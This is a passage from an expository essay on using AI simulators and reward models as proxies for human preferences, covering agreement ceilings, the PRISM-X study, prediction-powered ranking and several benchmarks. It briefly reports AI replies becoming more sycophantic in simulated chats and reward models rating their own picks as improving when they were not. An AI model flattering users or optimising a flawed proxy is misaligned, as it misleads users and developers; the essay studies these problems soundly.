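A smaller gap would do little harm unless pairs also changed order, which many did because training data are limited (see the last column of the table). To test the effect, Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and had each reward model pick the best. The model trained without swapped labels then scored the picks. Their advantage over random picks shrank as the share of swapped labels rose, and it disappeared at 50%, where the labels no longer contained any information. The models trained with swapped labels still gave their own picks higher scores when they had more responses to choose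 from, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have thought the responses were improving.

The small falls in accuracy are also more significant relative to the model's advantage over guessing. With no swaps, the model was right on only about 67% of the test pairs, 17 points better than guessing, so a fall of 4.5 points removed about a quarter of that advantage. The test labels also came from people, and some of them were probably wrong.

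When Wu swapped the 30% of labels for which the original model gave the smallest gap between responses, the reward signal almost disappeared, but swapping the 30% with the largest gap left it mostly intact. Wu argues that people are most likely to be unsure about close pairs, which would make ordinary mistakes more damaging than random ones. But the experiment swapped every label in the chosen group. People who guess on close pairs get half of them right, so guessing on 30% of pairs would swap only about 15% of the labels, and in no consistent direction.

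### Close pairs and clear pairs

These studies suggest that people judge close pairs less consistently than clear ones. The evidence includes the three-day retest, the near-ties in Dsouza and Kovatchev's data, and the steady ratings of the harmless questions about Goldman Sachs. Earlier evidence from moral choices showed the same pattern. For AI responses, this remains a hypothesis, because the only direct retest by strength of preference had ten participants, and they failed to repeat about a quarter of even their "much better" judgements.

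If the pattern holds, average repeatability depends on the mix of close and clear pairs, as a proxy's score does. Strong preferences made up 61% of the repeated judgements in the three-day retest, but 43% of the preferences in the main dataset (291 of 673). With the main dataset's mix, the 68% average would fall to about 65%.

To test the pattern, researchers need a way to identify close pairs. They could use pairs on which people disagree, but people may disagree because they hold firm and opposite preferences. In Abercrombie and colleagues' experiment, people mostly repeated their own labels but disagreed with one another on 14.5% of texts. On another 36.5%, they often disagreed both with one another and with their own earlier labels.

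Asking people how strongly they prefer a response is more direct, but the three-day retest used the same first answer both to measure strength and to check for agreement. If someone misread a pair and called the wrong response "much better", that mistake would both put the pair in the strong group and make the two answers disagree. Researchers could solve this problem by asking each person three times, using the first answer to sort the pairs by strength and the second and third to measure repeatability.

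## How closely a proxy can agree with an inconsistent person

Suppose the library visitor usually prefers longer hours to more desks, but picks desks one time in five. A language model that always predicts longer hours will get 20% of her answers wrong, and another hour of interviewing wouldn't help. The *ceiling* is the highest average agreement any proxy could reach with a person's answers. Researchers often estimate it by asking people the same question twice and measuring how often the two answers agree. This estimate is usually too low, because a good proxy can match a person's answers more often than her own two answers match each other.

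### One pair of options

Call the option she picks more often her usual favourite, and the chance that she picks it *q*. If her first answer doesn't influence her second, the earlier formula for matching answers applies, with 1 − *q* as her error rate:

self-agreement = *q*² + (1 − *q*)².

A perfect proxy always predicts her usual favourite, so it matches any one of her answers with probability *q*. When *q* is 0.8, the proxy agrees with her 80% of the time, but she agrees with herself only 68% of the time. The proxy's rate is higher because it never slips, whereas a slip in either of her own two answers can make them differ.

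On the tau scale (twice the agreement, minus 1), her self-agreement is (2*q* − 1)², or 0.36 here, and the ceiling is 2*q* − 1, or 0.6. For a single pair, the ceiling is the square root of self-agreement.

A proxy that copied her inconsistency by randomly predicting longer hours 80% of the time would agree with her only 68% of the time. That is as good as asking her again, which may be all the library needs. Self-agreement is therefore a sensible target for a proxy, though a proxy can exceed it.

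### Pairs of different difficulty

Most lists contain some pairs that a person finds easy and others that she finds close. Let *s* stand for 2*q* − 1, which is 1 for a pair she always answers the same way and 0 for a pair on which she tosses a coin. Across a whole list, self-agreement on the tau scale is the average of *s*², and the ceiling is the average of *s*. The two averages are linked by

(average of *s*)² = average of *s*² − variance of *s*.

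The variance can't be negative, so the ceiling can't exceed the square root of self-agreement. And because *s* is never more than 1, *s*² is never more than *s*, so the ceiling can't be lower than self-agreement. On the tau scale,

self-agreement ≤ ceiling ≤ √(self-agreement).

Suppose the visitor picks her usual favourite 95% of the time on half of the pairs and 60% of the time on the other half, so the values of *s* are 0.9 and 0.2. Her self-agreement is (0.81 + 0.04)/2 = 0.425, and the ceiling is (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.55. In percentages, she would repeat 71% of her choices and a perfect proxy would match 77.5% of them. Someone who knew only the 71% could conclude that the ceiling was between 71% and 83%, where the upper limit comes from the square root of 0.425, which is 0.65.

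The ceiling on a proxy's agreement with an inconsistent person is at the top of the range when she finds all pairs equally hard. It is at the bottom when she is certain about some pairs and guesses on the rest, for example when she sorts only ten of fifty tasks and leaves the others in random order.

These bounds appear in another form in machine learning. *Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML* (2020) defines the *Bayes error rate* as the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve. It cites a result by Cover and Hart that links this rate to the error rate of a program that copies the label of the most similar example it has seen. With unlimited examples, the most similar one is practically the same question asked again, so the program's error rate corresponds to the share of answers that people change.

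### What a 23% rate of changed answers allows

Jenke and King found that an average of 23% of people changed their answer to a repeated two-option question. Self-agreement is then 77%, or 0.54 on the tau scale, and the square root of 0.54 is 0.73. The ceiling therefore lies between 77% and 87% agreement. Other rates give these ranges:

| Same answer both times | Self-agreement (tau) | Ceiling (tau) | Ceiling (agreement) |
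|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.45 | 60% to 72% |
| 70% | 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.63 | 70% to 82% |
| 77% | 0.54 | 0.54 to 0.73 | 77% to 87% |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 to 0.89 | 90% to 95% |

The range is wide enough that a proxy that matched 77% of people's answers might be perfect, or might get one in seven of their usual favourites wrong.

Clayton and colleagues tested whether people repeated their choices less often when a candidate's positions clashed with one another, when the descriptions were longer or more complicated, or when the two candidates were more alike. In realistic surveys, none of these made a systematic difference. This is some evidence that every pair is about equally hard, in which case the ceiling should be near 87%.

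But each of these figures is an average over many people. One pair of candidates may be easy for a loyal party voter and a toss-up for someone who likes one candidate's party and the other's experience. The reverse may be true of another pair. Both pairs would then have the same average repeatability, although each voter is certain about one and guesses on the other. In that case, the ceiling would be at the bottom of its range. Differences in how carefully people answer also lower the ceiling.

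Asking each question four times would narrow the range. If every answer had a 13% chance of error, people would split their four answers evenly on about 8% of questions. If they instead answered 46% of questions at random and the rest without error, which also produces 23% changed answers, they would split evenly on about 17%.

### The correction for attenuation

The square root has a long history in psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman showed that random error makes two measures look less closely related than they are, and proposed a *correction for attenuation*. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* gives the formula:

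corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

Reliability here is the correlation between two measurements of the same thing. A perfect proxy has no random error, so its reliability is 1, and it correlates perfectly with the person's real preferences. Only the random error in her answers lowers the proxy's correlation with them, so that correlation equals the square root of the answers' reliability. If her answers on two occasions correlate at 0.64, a perfect proxy would correlate with either set at 0.8.

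Researchers in other fields have also mistaken reliability for the limit. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well computer models predict brain recordings, cites van Bree and colleagues' finding that neuroscientists often treat the agreement between two halves of their data as the highest correlation a model could reach. That agreement is a limit on the square of the correlation. In the example above, a model with a correlation of 0.64 would look perfect at only 80% of the maximum.

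*Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) sets two targets for programs that grade essays: the score of a program that makes no errors, and the score of a program that errs as much as a single human rater. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) applies the same distinction to spoken fluency in a second language. The average score from 80 raters had a reliability of 0.979, so a perfect program could correlate with it at 0.99. A single trained rater's scores correlated with it at only 0.62.

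The ceiling is so high in that case because the errors of 80 raters mostly cancel. Averaging the answers of 80 library visitors would remove this visitor's own tastes along with her errors, so the library would have to ask her the same question several times instead. If she picks longer hours 80% of the time, the majority of three answers will favour longer hours 90% of the time, which raises the ceiling from 80% to 90%.

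Language models usually answer with less random variation than people do. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025) measured how consistently models and people answered questions about the same psychological trait, on a scale where 1 is perfectly consistent. The average was 0.87 for models and 0.75 for people. The links in the models' answers were also stronger than those in the human data, but correcting for noise in the human answers removed most of the difference.

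Some studies of digital twins divide the twins' accuracy by people's self-agreement. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), twins predicted people's answers with an average accuracy of 71.7%, while people matched their own earlier answers with an accuracy of 81.7%, a ratio of about 88%. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports a ratio of 86% for Park and colleagues' interview-based models. If all the questions in *Twin-2K-500* had offered two options, a perfect twin could have reached up to 90% accuracy, and dividing by that figure instead would lower the ratio from 88% to about 80%. Dividing by self-agreement also makes weak predictions look better than they are, since tossing a coin on two-option questions would give a ratio of 61%.

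Dividing tau by the ceiling avoids that problem, because guessing scores 0, but the result can still mislead. Take the visitor with values of *s* of 0.9 and 0.2, and suppose a proxy knows her usual favourite in every clear pair but guesses on the close ones. It gets 75% of her favourites right. Its tau is 0.45 and the ceiling is 0.55, and dividing one by the other gives 0.82, which suggests that it knows 91% of them. Proxies probably do better on clear pairs in general, so the correction will tend to flatter them. (The pairs they miss are also the ones she cares least about.)

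The classical correction is unstable, too. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* simulated realistic psychological tests with a true correlation of 0.80 and found corrected values from 0.38 to 1.72, although no correlation can exceed 1. *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* derives a margin of error that accounts for uncertainty in the correlation and in both reliabilities. Calculating it from published summaries requires strong assumptions, such as normally distributed scores.

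### When the calculation fails

The bounds assume that a person's two answers are independent and that her preferences stay the same between them. If she repeats her first answer from memory, the calculated ceiling will be too high.

A real change of preference has the opposite effect. The man in the canteen had low self-agreement, but a proxy that knew the weather could have predicted both of his rankings. The same difficulty arises with brain recordings, where Maier and colleagues show that one common method underestimates the ceiling when a person's response to the same stimulus changes systematically between trials, for example because of the person's internal state.

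Consistent mistakes don't reduce the highest agreement a proxy can reach. If the visitor always favours the option the form lists first, a proxy can match her answers by copying this habit, without any information about what she wants.

A proxy that returns a ranked list must also fit all its predictions into one order. If the visitor's usual choices form a circular triad, no single order can match them all, so the real ceiling is below the calculated one. The pairs within a ranking don't have to be independent, because dependence between them doesn't change the average over pairs.

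### PRISM-X

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, used people's self-agreement to judge simulated users. In September 2025 they re-recruited 530 people from 52 countries who had rated AI responses for the PRISM dataset about two years earlier. Each participant compared four AI models, all based on Meta's Llama:

| Model | Preference information | Estimated chance of ranking first |
|---|---|---|
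| Generic | none from PRISM | 22% |
| Pooled | trained on all PRISM participants' preferences | 30% |
| Individual | trained on the same preferences, with a learned component for each person | 31% |
| Prompted | a description of the participant in its instructions | 17% |

Participants compared four models in each of four rounds, which covered a topic of their choice, something that reflected their values, something controversial, and their emotional wellbeing. In each round, they typed one opening message and saw all four replies side by side. They then chatted with all four models for at least two minutes, without knowing which was which. The researchers shuffled the models' positions on the screen. Afterwards, participants ranked the four conversations and rated each from 0 to 100.

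To simulate users, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant. It received the participant's demographic details, a description of their values, and a statement they had written in 2023 about how they wanted AI to behave. In one condition, GPT-4o read the participant's four real conversations and ranked them. In another, it received only the type of topic, held its own conversations with the four models, and ranked those.

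The researchers left out trials with technical errors, which left 1,855 rankings from 497 people. To measure self-agreement, they turned each participant's ratings into a ranking and compared it with the ranking the same person had just given:

| Compared with the participant's ranking | Tau | Same first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 68.8% |
| Simulator that read the real conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% |
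| Simulator that held its own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| Random order | 0 | 25% |

Both simulators beat chance, but so would a pooled baseline that gives everybody the same ranking, with the individual model first, followed by the pooled, generic and prompted models. Based on Kirk and colleagues' estimates of how often people prefer each model to each of the others, this ranking would have a tau of about 0.18 and get the first choice right about 31% of the time. The simulator that read the real conversations had only a slightly higher tau than the baseline, but was clearly better at identifying the first choice. The other simulator had a lower tau than the baseline.

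The baseline has an advantage because it uses the models' identities and other people's rankings of them. A researcher testing new models would have no such rankings. The simulator given the real conversations also had an advantage, because those conversations included the participants' own messages. A participant who thanked one model and argued with another had already revealed part of their ranking.

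### Why the simulators scored so low

Outdated profiles are one possible explanation, since the participants had described their preferences two years earlier. But when they saw their old statements again, 92% agreed that these still reflected what they wanted, even though the share who used AI language models daily had risen from 5% to 32% over the same period.

Approving a familiar statement is easier than writing the same one again, though, and 46.8% of participants edited theirs. Kirk and colleagues call the edits small. They averaged 121 inserted, deleted or replaced characters, about one sentence in statements that were originally two to five sentences long. The only theme that became significantly more common was a wish for personalised guidance, which rose from 42% of participants to 50%.

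Even if the statements were still accurate, they may not have helped much in ranking four conversations. Chen and colleagues had already found that stated priorities in PRISM barely improved predictions of which response a person would rate higher. A statement like "I want honest, direct answers" may stay true for years, but it helps little if all four models are honest and direct.

The simulators that held their own conversations also favoured general policy debates, such as universal basic income and remote work, while only the human participants raised some sensitive topics, such as abortion and immigration to the UK. In a third condition, Kirk and colleagues gave the simulator the participant's real opening message, and tau stayed at about 0.1. The choice of topic therefore can't be the main problem, although the conversations could still diverge after the first message.

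Position bias was a clearer fault. The simulators were told to ignore the order of the models on the screen, but they favored the one shown first. If order had no effect, each position would get 25% of the first choices. For human participants, the shares ranged from 23% to 29%. Simulators that held their own conversations ranked the first model shown as their top choice 44.9% of the time and the last model only 7.2%. For simulators that read the real conversations, the figures were 33.8% and 15.0%.

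Because the order was random, this bias adds noise to each simulated ranking. A researcher could reduce the noise by having the simulator rank the same four conversations in several different orders and averaging the results. GPT-4o was also an old model by 2026, and Kirk and colleagues describe their method as relatively naive. A better simulator could close some of the gap, but how much depends on how closely any proxy can agree with an inconsistent person.

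### Whether 0.57 is a ceiling

Kirk and colleagues call the participants' self-agreement of 0.57 a ceiling. If ratings and rankings are equally noisy, independent measurements of the same preferences, the ceiling on a proxy's agreement is between 0.57 and its square root, about 0.75. Under the same assumption, the ceiling for agreement on the first choice is between 69% and 82%. The better simulator's tau of 0.22 is 39% of the way from chance to 0.57, but only 29% of the way from chance to 0.75.

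Participants rated the conversations right after ranking them, so the two answers were probably not independent. Suppose a quarter of participants set their ratings to match their ranking. The other three-quarters would then need an average tau of only 0.43 to produce 0.57 overall. If 0.43 were everyone's true repeatability, the highest possible ceiling would be 0.65 instead of 0.75. A passing mood or one irritating reply could also have affected both answers the same way, making people look more consistent than they would be a week later.

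The change of format, by contrast, lowers the agreement between ratings and rankings, even if the person would give exactly the same ranking again. Someone might rank a warm conversation first but give a higher rating to a more informative one, for the same reason that Slovic's casino players chose one bet and put a higher price on another.

One format may also be noisier than the other. If rankings reflected people's preferences with an *s* of 0.95 and ratings with an *s* of 0.60, the two would agree at 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57, and a perfect proxy could score 0.95 against the rankings. If the figures were reversed, it could score only 0.60. The 0.75 is therefore a rough guide, and the true ceiling could be higher if the ratings are noisier.

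Tied ratings lower tau further, unless the researcher leaves them out. A participant who gives two conversations 70 points each has not ranked one above the other, so that pair adds nothing to tau on average, whether the researcher counts it as zero or decides it by coin toss. If a tenth of all pairs were tied, an overall tau of 0.57 would mean a tau of 0.63 on the remaining pairs. Exact ties are less likely on a scale of 0 to 100 than on a scale of 1 to 5, so this effect may be small.

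The simulator that held its own conversations ranked different conversations from the ones the participant ranked, so neither 0.57 nor 0.75 is the right limit for it. A fairer comparison would be how well a participant's ranking of the four models on one topic predicts their ranking on another. Each participant ranked the models on four topics, so this figure could be calculated from the dataset. It might well be much lower than 0.57, since a model that gives good emotional support may be dull on politics.

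Agreement also depends on the measure. When participants said how much they would pay for each model, their highest bid went to their highest-rated model 72.3% of the time. Their behaviour, such as which model they replied to first, matched their stated favourite only about 30% to 39% of the time. A proxy could therefore reach the ceiling for rankings and still predict poorly which model someone would talk to.

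To estimate the ceiling for rankings directly, researchers could show participants the same four conversations a week later and ask for a new ranking. This would keep the format the same and remove most of the effect of memory, but some participants would drop out.

### The average result

The simulators did far better at reproducing the average result. Kirk and colleagues fitted separate Plackett-Luce models to the human and simulated rankings and compared the estimated worths of the four AI models. The correlation was 0.99 for simulators that read the real conversations and 0.98 for simulators that held their own conversations.

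With only four models, every correlation from −1 to 1 is about equally likely by chance, so a correlation of at least 0.98 would come up about 1% of the time. The match is probably not luck, but a high correlation doesn't guarantee the right order. The simulators with the correlation of 0.99 swapped the top two models, a minor mistake because people preferred the individual model to the pooled one in only about 51% of comparisons. The simulators that started from the participant's opening message had a correlation of 0.95 and swapped the bottom two, which is more serious because people preferred the generic model to the prompted one 57% of the time.

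A simulator can get the average right without using any participant's profile or conversations. Suppose it copied the ranking of another participant picked at random. Over many trials, its worths would match the human ones almost perfectly, but its average tau would be only about 0.04. Random mistakes and position effects also largely cancel over 1,855 trials, because the researchers shuffled the order each time.

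Shared tastes in style may explain part of the match, since human participants and simulators favoured longer conversations to about the same extent. First replies from the individual and pooled models both averaged 355 characters, against 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one. Ranking the models by the length of their first replies would therefore have produced the human order, except that the individual and pooled models would have tied for first.

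## Whether preference proxies can be used to compare AI systems

Suppose the library wants an AI assistant for its help desk and has to choose between two, A and B. Asking visitors to compare hundreds of pairs of answers would take weeks. The library could instead interview 200 visitors, build a proxy for each of them and let the proxies do the comparing. AI developers do something similar when a language model judges their systems' answers in place of people. The argument for trusting the result runs as follows:

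1. Visitors have an order of preference over the assistants' answers.
2. The interviews capture that order well enough for the proxies to predict it.
3. Proxies that agree with visitors on the items the library checked will also agree with them on new answers.
4. The proxies' mistakes do not favour either assistant.
5. Therefore, the assistant that the proxies prefer is the one that visitors prefer.

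Many people seem to have no settled ranking of AI responses, since they often choose differently when asked again. The library can still find out whether its visitors prefer assistant A or B if those without a settled ranking guess at random, because their votes will split about evenly, which narrows the gap between the two but doesn't reverse it. But if they pick the longer answer instead, their votes favor the wordier assistant.

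The interviews look like a weaker part of the method, since personal information has improved predictions very little. The defender can reasonably reply that the library is choosing one assistant for everybody, so the proxies only have to get visitors' shared tastes right. But then there is much less reason to interview anyone.

A check on carpets and printers is poor evidence that a proxy can compare new answers, such as two replies about an overdue book. The library could instead check the proxies on a sample of answers from A and B. Even that may not be enough if the proxies also write the questions. Kirk and colleagues found that when the simulators in PRISM-X held their own conversations, the AI models' replies were more sycophantic (flattering and quick to agree), more specific and more opinionated than in the participants' chats. The simulated users were therefore judging behaviour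 that the real participants had not encountered. Having proxies judge real visitors' conversations avoids this problem, but visitors then have to hold those conversations.

### One person's choice and the popular choice

A proxy can identify which assistant visitors prefer overall even if it poorly predicts which of two answers a particular visitor will prefer. Suppose visitors choose A's answer in 60% of comparisons. A proxy that always picks A identifies the more popular assistant, but it makes the same prediction for every visitor and is wrong about 40% of individual choices. The simulators in PRISM-X showed a similar pattern, with a tau of 0.22 or less for individual rankings but an almost perfect match on the average.

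A panel's average ranking can be reliable even when its members hardly agree. *TasteBench* (2026) tests whether AI models can predict how people will rate foods. Its median taster agreed with the average of the other tasters on only 65% of product pairs, and Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.077. Yet the panel's average ranking had a split-half reliability of 0.825, because personal tastes and random errors largely cancel across a panel. The best model agreed with the average on 66.1% of the same pairs, slightly more often than the median taster. Across all pairs within a food category, it was about as accurate as a panel of two. A manufacturer could use it in place of two tasters, but shouldn't expect it to predict what a particular customer will enjoy.

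### What random error costs

If a proxy's mistakes are random, they make the difference between two systems look smaller. Suppose again that visitors prefer A's answer in 60% of comparisons and B's in 40%, a margin of 20 percentage points. A proxy with a tau of 0.22 matches a visitor's choice 61% of the time. If it errs equally often whichever assistant the visitor chose, A will win

0.61 × 0.60 + 0.39 × 0.40 = 0.522

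of the proxy's comparisons. The margin is now 4.4 points, or 22% of the original. In general,

proxy's margin = tau × people's margin.

The random variation in a measured margin shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. Detecting a margin that is 22% as large therefore takes 1/0.22², or about 21, times as many comparisons. The table shows roughly how many the library would need for an 80% chance of detecting visitors' preference for A, using the usual 5% threshold for significance:

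| Who compares the answers | Tau with visitors | Margin for A | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors | – | 20 points | 190 |
| Proxy with 90% agreement | 0.80 | 16 points | 300 |
| Proxy with 78.5% agreement | 0.57 | 11.4 points | 600 |
| Proxy with 70% agreement | 0.40 | 8 points | 1,220 |
| Proxy with 61% agreement | 0.22 | 4.4 points | 4,050 |

Even the weakest proxy in the table could save money, since a language model's judgement may well cost less than a twentieth of a person's. But the comparisons have to involve different questions, because having the proxy judge the same pair of answers twenty times adds little. A library with only 1,000 recorded questions therefore has too few to make up for a tau of 0.22.

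The calculation treats the proxy as a noisy copy of each visitor, which may be too pessimistic. If the simulators in PRISM-X had shrunk every margin to 22% of its true size, their estimates of how often people would rank each model first would have been off by about 4.5 percentage points. Kirk and colleagues report a typical error equivalent to about one point. A simulator can mispredict individuals' choices and still match the population's general preferences, although the popular models' longer replies may also have reduced the error.

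### Why more comparisons do not remove a bias

Now suppose that visitors prefer A by 10 points, but B writes longer answers and the proxy has a bias towards length worth 6 points. With a tau of 0.22, the proxy's expected margin for A is

0.22 × 10 − 6 = −3.8 points.

With 100 comparisons, random variation would still put A ahead about 35% of the time, but with 10,000 this would happen less than once in 10,000 attempts. Collecting more comparisons would only make the library more confident in the wrong assistant. It also takes less bias to reverse this result when the proxy is weak. Any bias above 2.2 points would be enough here, compared with 8 points for a proxy with a tau of 0.8.

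A taste for long answers is a bias only if it differs from people's own. In PRISM-X it didn't, but people and simulators differed on what Kirk and colleagues call relationship-seeking, which means acting like a friend instead of a tool. Each extra point on a ten-point scale raised the odds of ranking a conversation first by 12% for people but lowered them by about 4% for simulators that held their own conversations. A developer who used these simulators to compare a friendly assistant with a businesslike one would underestimate the friendly one's popularity. (People also rewarded sycophancy, so a proxy that copied their choices perfectly might still favour an assistant that serves them badly in the long run.)

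Developers can deal with a bias they know about, for example by shuffling the order of the answers or comparing answers of similar length, but biases they don't suspect are harder to correct. Prolific found that its predictions of people's choices did not account for whether an answer fitted the person's situation or whether it committed to a recommendation instead of hedging. If B commits more often than A, a proxy that leaves this out will underrate B no matter how many questions are used. To detect this, the library would have to ask some visitors to compare A and B themselves.

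### Correcting a proxy with human comparisons

A statistical method called *prediction-powered inference* uses a small set of human comparisons to correct the result from a large set made by a model. Suppose the proxies judge 10,000 pairs of answers and choose A in 48%. Visitors judge another 500 pairs and choose A in 55%, while the proxies choose A in only 49% of those 500. The proxies' figure is 6 points too low on the pairs that visitors also judged, so the library adds 6 points to the 48% and estimates that visitors prefer A in 54% of comparisons. This removes the bias on average, even if nobody knows its cause.

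The correction itself is uncertain, since it comes from only 500 pairs. A weak proxy could even make the estimate worse than the visitors' answers alone, so the method multiplies the proxies' answers by a weight between 0 and 1. With the best weight and an unlimited supply of proxy comparisons, the variance of the estimate is

(1 − *r*²) × the variance with human comparisons alone,

where *r* is the correlation between the proxy's and people's answers. For choices between two options that are each about equally popular, *r* is the same as tau. A proxy with a tau of 0.57 therefore saves about a third of the human comparisons, but one with a tau of 0.22 saves only 5%. If the library could be sure that this weaker proxy was unbiased, 4,050 of its judgements would replace all 190 human ones. If the library has to correct for a possible bias, the same proxy saves it about nine.

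*Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues, 2024) extended the method from a single estimate to a ranking. It estimates each system's *win rate*, the chance that people prefer its answer to that of another system picked at random. It then calculates a region that should contain all the true win rates at once, with a probability the researcher chooses, such as 95%. If one system has a higher win rate than another everywhere in that region, the method ranks it higher. Otherwise, it leaves their order undecided.

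Each system then gets a *rank-set*, a range of possible positions. If two of twelve systems are clearly better than a given one and seven are clearly worse, its rank-set runs from third to fifth place. The guarantee holds however poorly the model's judgements match people's, but a poor match makes the rank-sets wider.

The researchers tested this on 12 language models from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. Their standard was a ranking from 6,336 human comparisons. When GPT-4 judged the same pairs of answers, the most likely position differed from the standard for seven of the 12 models, including the top two. GPT-4's judgements also gave narrower rank-sets than the corrected method, which made the results look more certain, but they were wrong more often. Adding 990 human comparisons reduced the number of differences from seven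 to three. Some of this improvement was automatic, because the 990 comparisons were also part of the standard.

Combining human comparisons with judgements from GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus gave a better balance between narrow rank-sets and agreement with the standard than the 990 human comparisons alone. GPT-3.5, the weakest of the three judges, gave no such improvement, as expected from the variance formula.

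The guarantee is exact only as the number of human comparisons grows without limit, and it assumes that the questions and people's tastes stay the same. If the library replaces A with a new version, it needs new human comparisons. Chatzi and colleagues also mention that Boyeau and colleagues independently applied the same kind of correction to Bradley-Terry scores. The resulting margins of error were wide and overlapping, so the rank-sets would have been too broad to be useful.

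### Two recent evaluations

*Interactive Visual Gym* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests AI assistants that watch someone do a task, such as cooking in a simulated kitchen, and give advice along the way. Language models play most of the users. Two other language models score each piece of advice on five qualities, including whether it is factually correct and whether the user can act on it.

To see whether these scores reflect people's preferences, the researchers had 45 people each cook with three unnamed assistants. Participants ranked the assistants after each of three rounds. In each pair, the assistant ranked higher in more rounds counted as preferred. The scores agreed with participants' preferences on 78.5% of pairs, a tau of 0.57. Three assistants per person give at most 135 pairs, so the margin of error is at least 7 percentage points.

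This is good evidence that the scores measure something people care about, but weaker evidence about how systems of similar quality compare. The human study used seven assistants, from the small GPT-5.4 mini to the much larger GPT-5.5, and some pairs were probably easy to order. In the main cooking test, GPT-6 Astra scored 76.0 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 75.8. Agreement of 78.5% on other pairs is almost no evidence of which of these two systems people would prefer.

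The human study also checked the scores on sessions with real people, while the benchmark uses simulated users. The simulated users spoke about 30 times as often as the participants, even when the researchers measured time the same way for both. They replied to 79% of the assistant's remarks within a short period, while people replied to 2%. All the assistants face the same simulated users, which makes the comparison fairer, but an assistant that is good at conversation may gain more from talkative users than one that gives brief warnings.

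Participants ranked the assistants three times, but Zheng and colleagues don't report how often these rankings matched. Each assistant came with a different recipe in each round, so someone might change her ranking because an assistant gave better advice about pasta than about burritos. Combining three rounds should make the preferences steadier than those from a single round. Without a measure of repeatability, though, it's unclear whether 78.5% is close to the highest achievable figure.

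*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher prefers. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, researchers agreed on 53% of pairs of proposals, barely more than chance. Agreement was 68% for judgements made after discussion and with strong confidence.

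The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, all from researchers who felt strongly confident and whose scores for the two proposals differed by at least two points out of five. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The estimate for human researchers was 77%.

Baig and colleagues based the human figure on one score for each proposal, from a researcher who had not discussed it with the person who supplied the label. The two scores in a pair often came from different people, so a strict scorer could make the better proposal look worse. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals.

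Both figures measure agreement between different researchers, so they don't show how often one researcher would repeat a judgement. The researchers scored each proposal twice, but they discussed it in between, so a changed score could be a correction. In 17% of the disagreements, one of them had misread the proposal. A perfect model could match the labels more often than another researcher does, perhaps 87% of the time or more, so 77% is not an upper limit for models.

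Agreement of 60% corresponds to a tau of 0.20. If Fable 5's errors were random, a developer comparing two systems' proposals would need about 25 times as many comparisons from Fable 5 as from the researchers who supplied the labels. But the errors do not appear to be random. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall figure of 60% therefore implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question.

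Baig and colleagues found that the models put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question, although both the models and the researchers were told not to focus on this. When they hid the question, the models' accuracy on the 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. A fair comparison of AI systems gives both the same question, so if the question is visible to the judging models, a system that sticks closely to it would have an unfair advantage. The 18 pairs are too few to tell how large that advantage would be.

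A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that either the models or the researchers had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to judge 15 proposals, or six minutes each, before an hour of discussion. More effort helped Fable 5, which rose from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest. The researchers' judgements might also have changed with more time, so a model that matched their current labels perfectly could still differ from their considered views.

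### Different populations with the same totals

Even a perfect count of people's pairwise choices can leave out information a developer needs. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues) describes two populations ranking six models, *a* to *f*. In the first, 60% of people rank them *a b c d e f* and the other 40% rank them in reverse. In the second, ten equally large groups each rank the models differently, but everyone's favourite is *a*, *b* or *c*, and everyone ranks *f* fourth.

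In both populations, the model that comes earlier in the alphabet wins every pairwise comparison by 60% to 40%. Bradley-Terry, like any other method that uses only these totals, will therefore produce the same ranking for both. In the second population, everyone who tries the top three models will find their favourite among them, but in the first, 40% of people will find only the three models they like least.

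Haghtalab and colleagues propose a rule to prevent this. In a list of the top *k* models, no more than 1/*k* of people should prefer some model outside the list to everything on it. In the divided population, the top three break this rule because 40% of people, more than a third, prefer *f* to *a*, *b* and *c*. Moving *f* into the top three would fix this. In simulations based on LMArena votes, the standard ranking sometimes broke the rule for the top four or five models, while the researchers' methods satisfied it for lists of every length.

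Those methods need several comparisons from each person to show whether the people who prefer *f* to *a* also prefer it to *b* and *c*. They also assume that people always answer consistently. In practice, random mistakes would make it harder to tell whether the same 40% of people prefer *f* in every comparison or different people do in each.

A proxy that predicts the popular choice for everybody would correctly predict *a* as the winner in both populations, but it could not detect the 40% who want *f*. Proxies for individual people could detect them only if they captured differences between people, which they have predicted much less well than averages.
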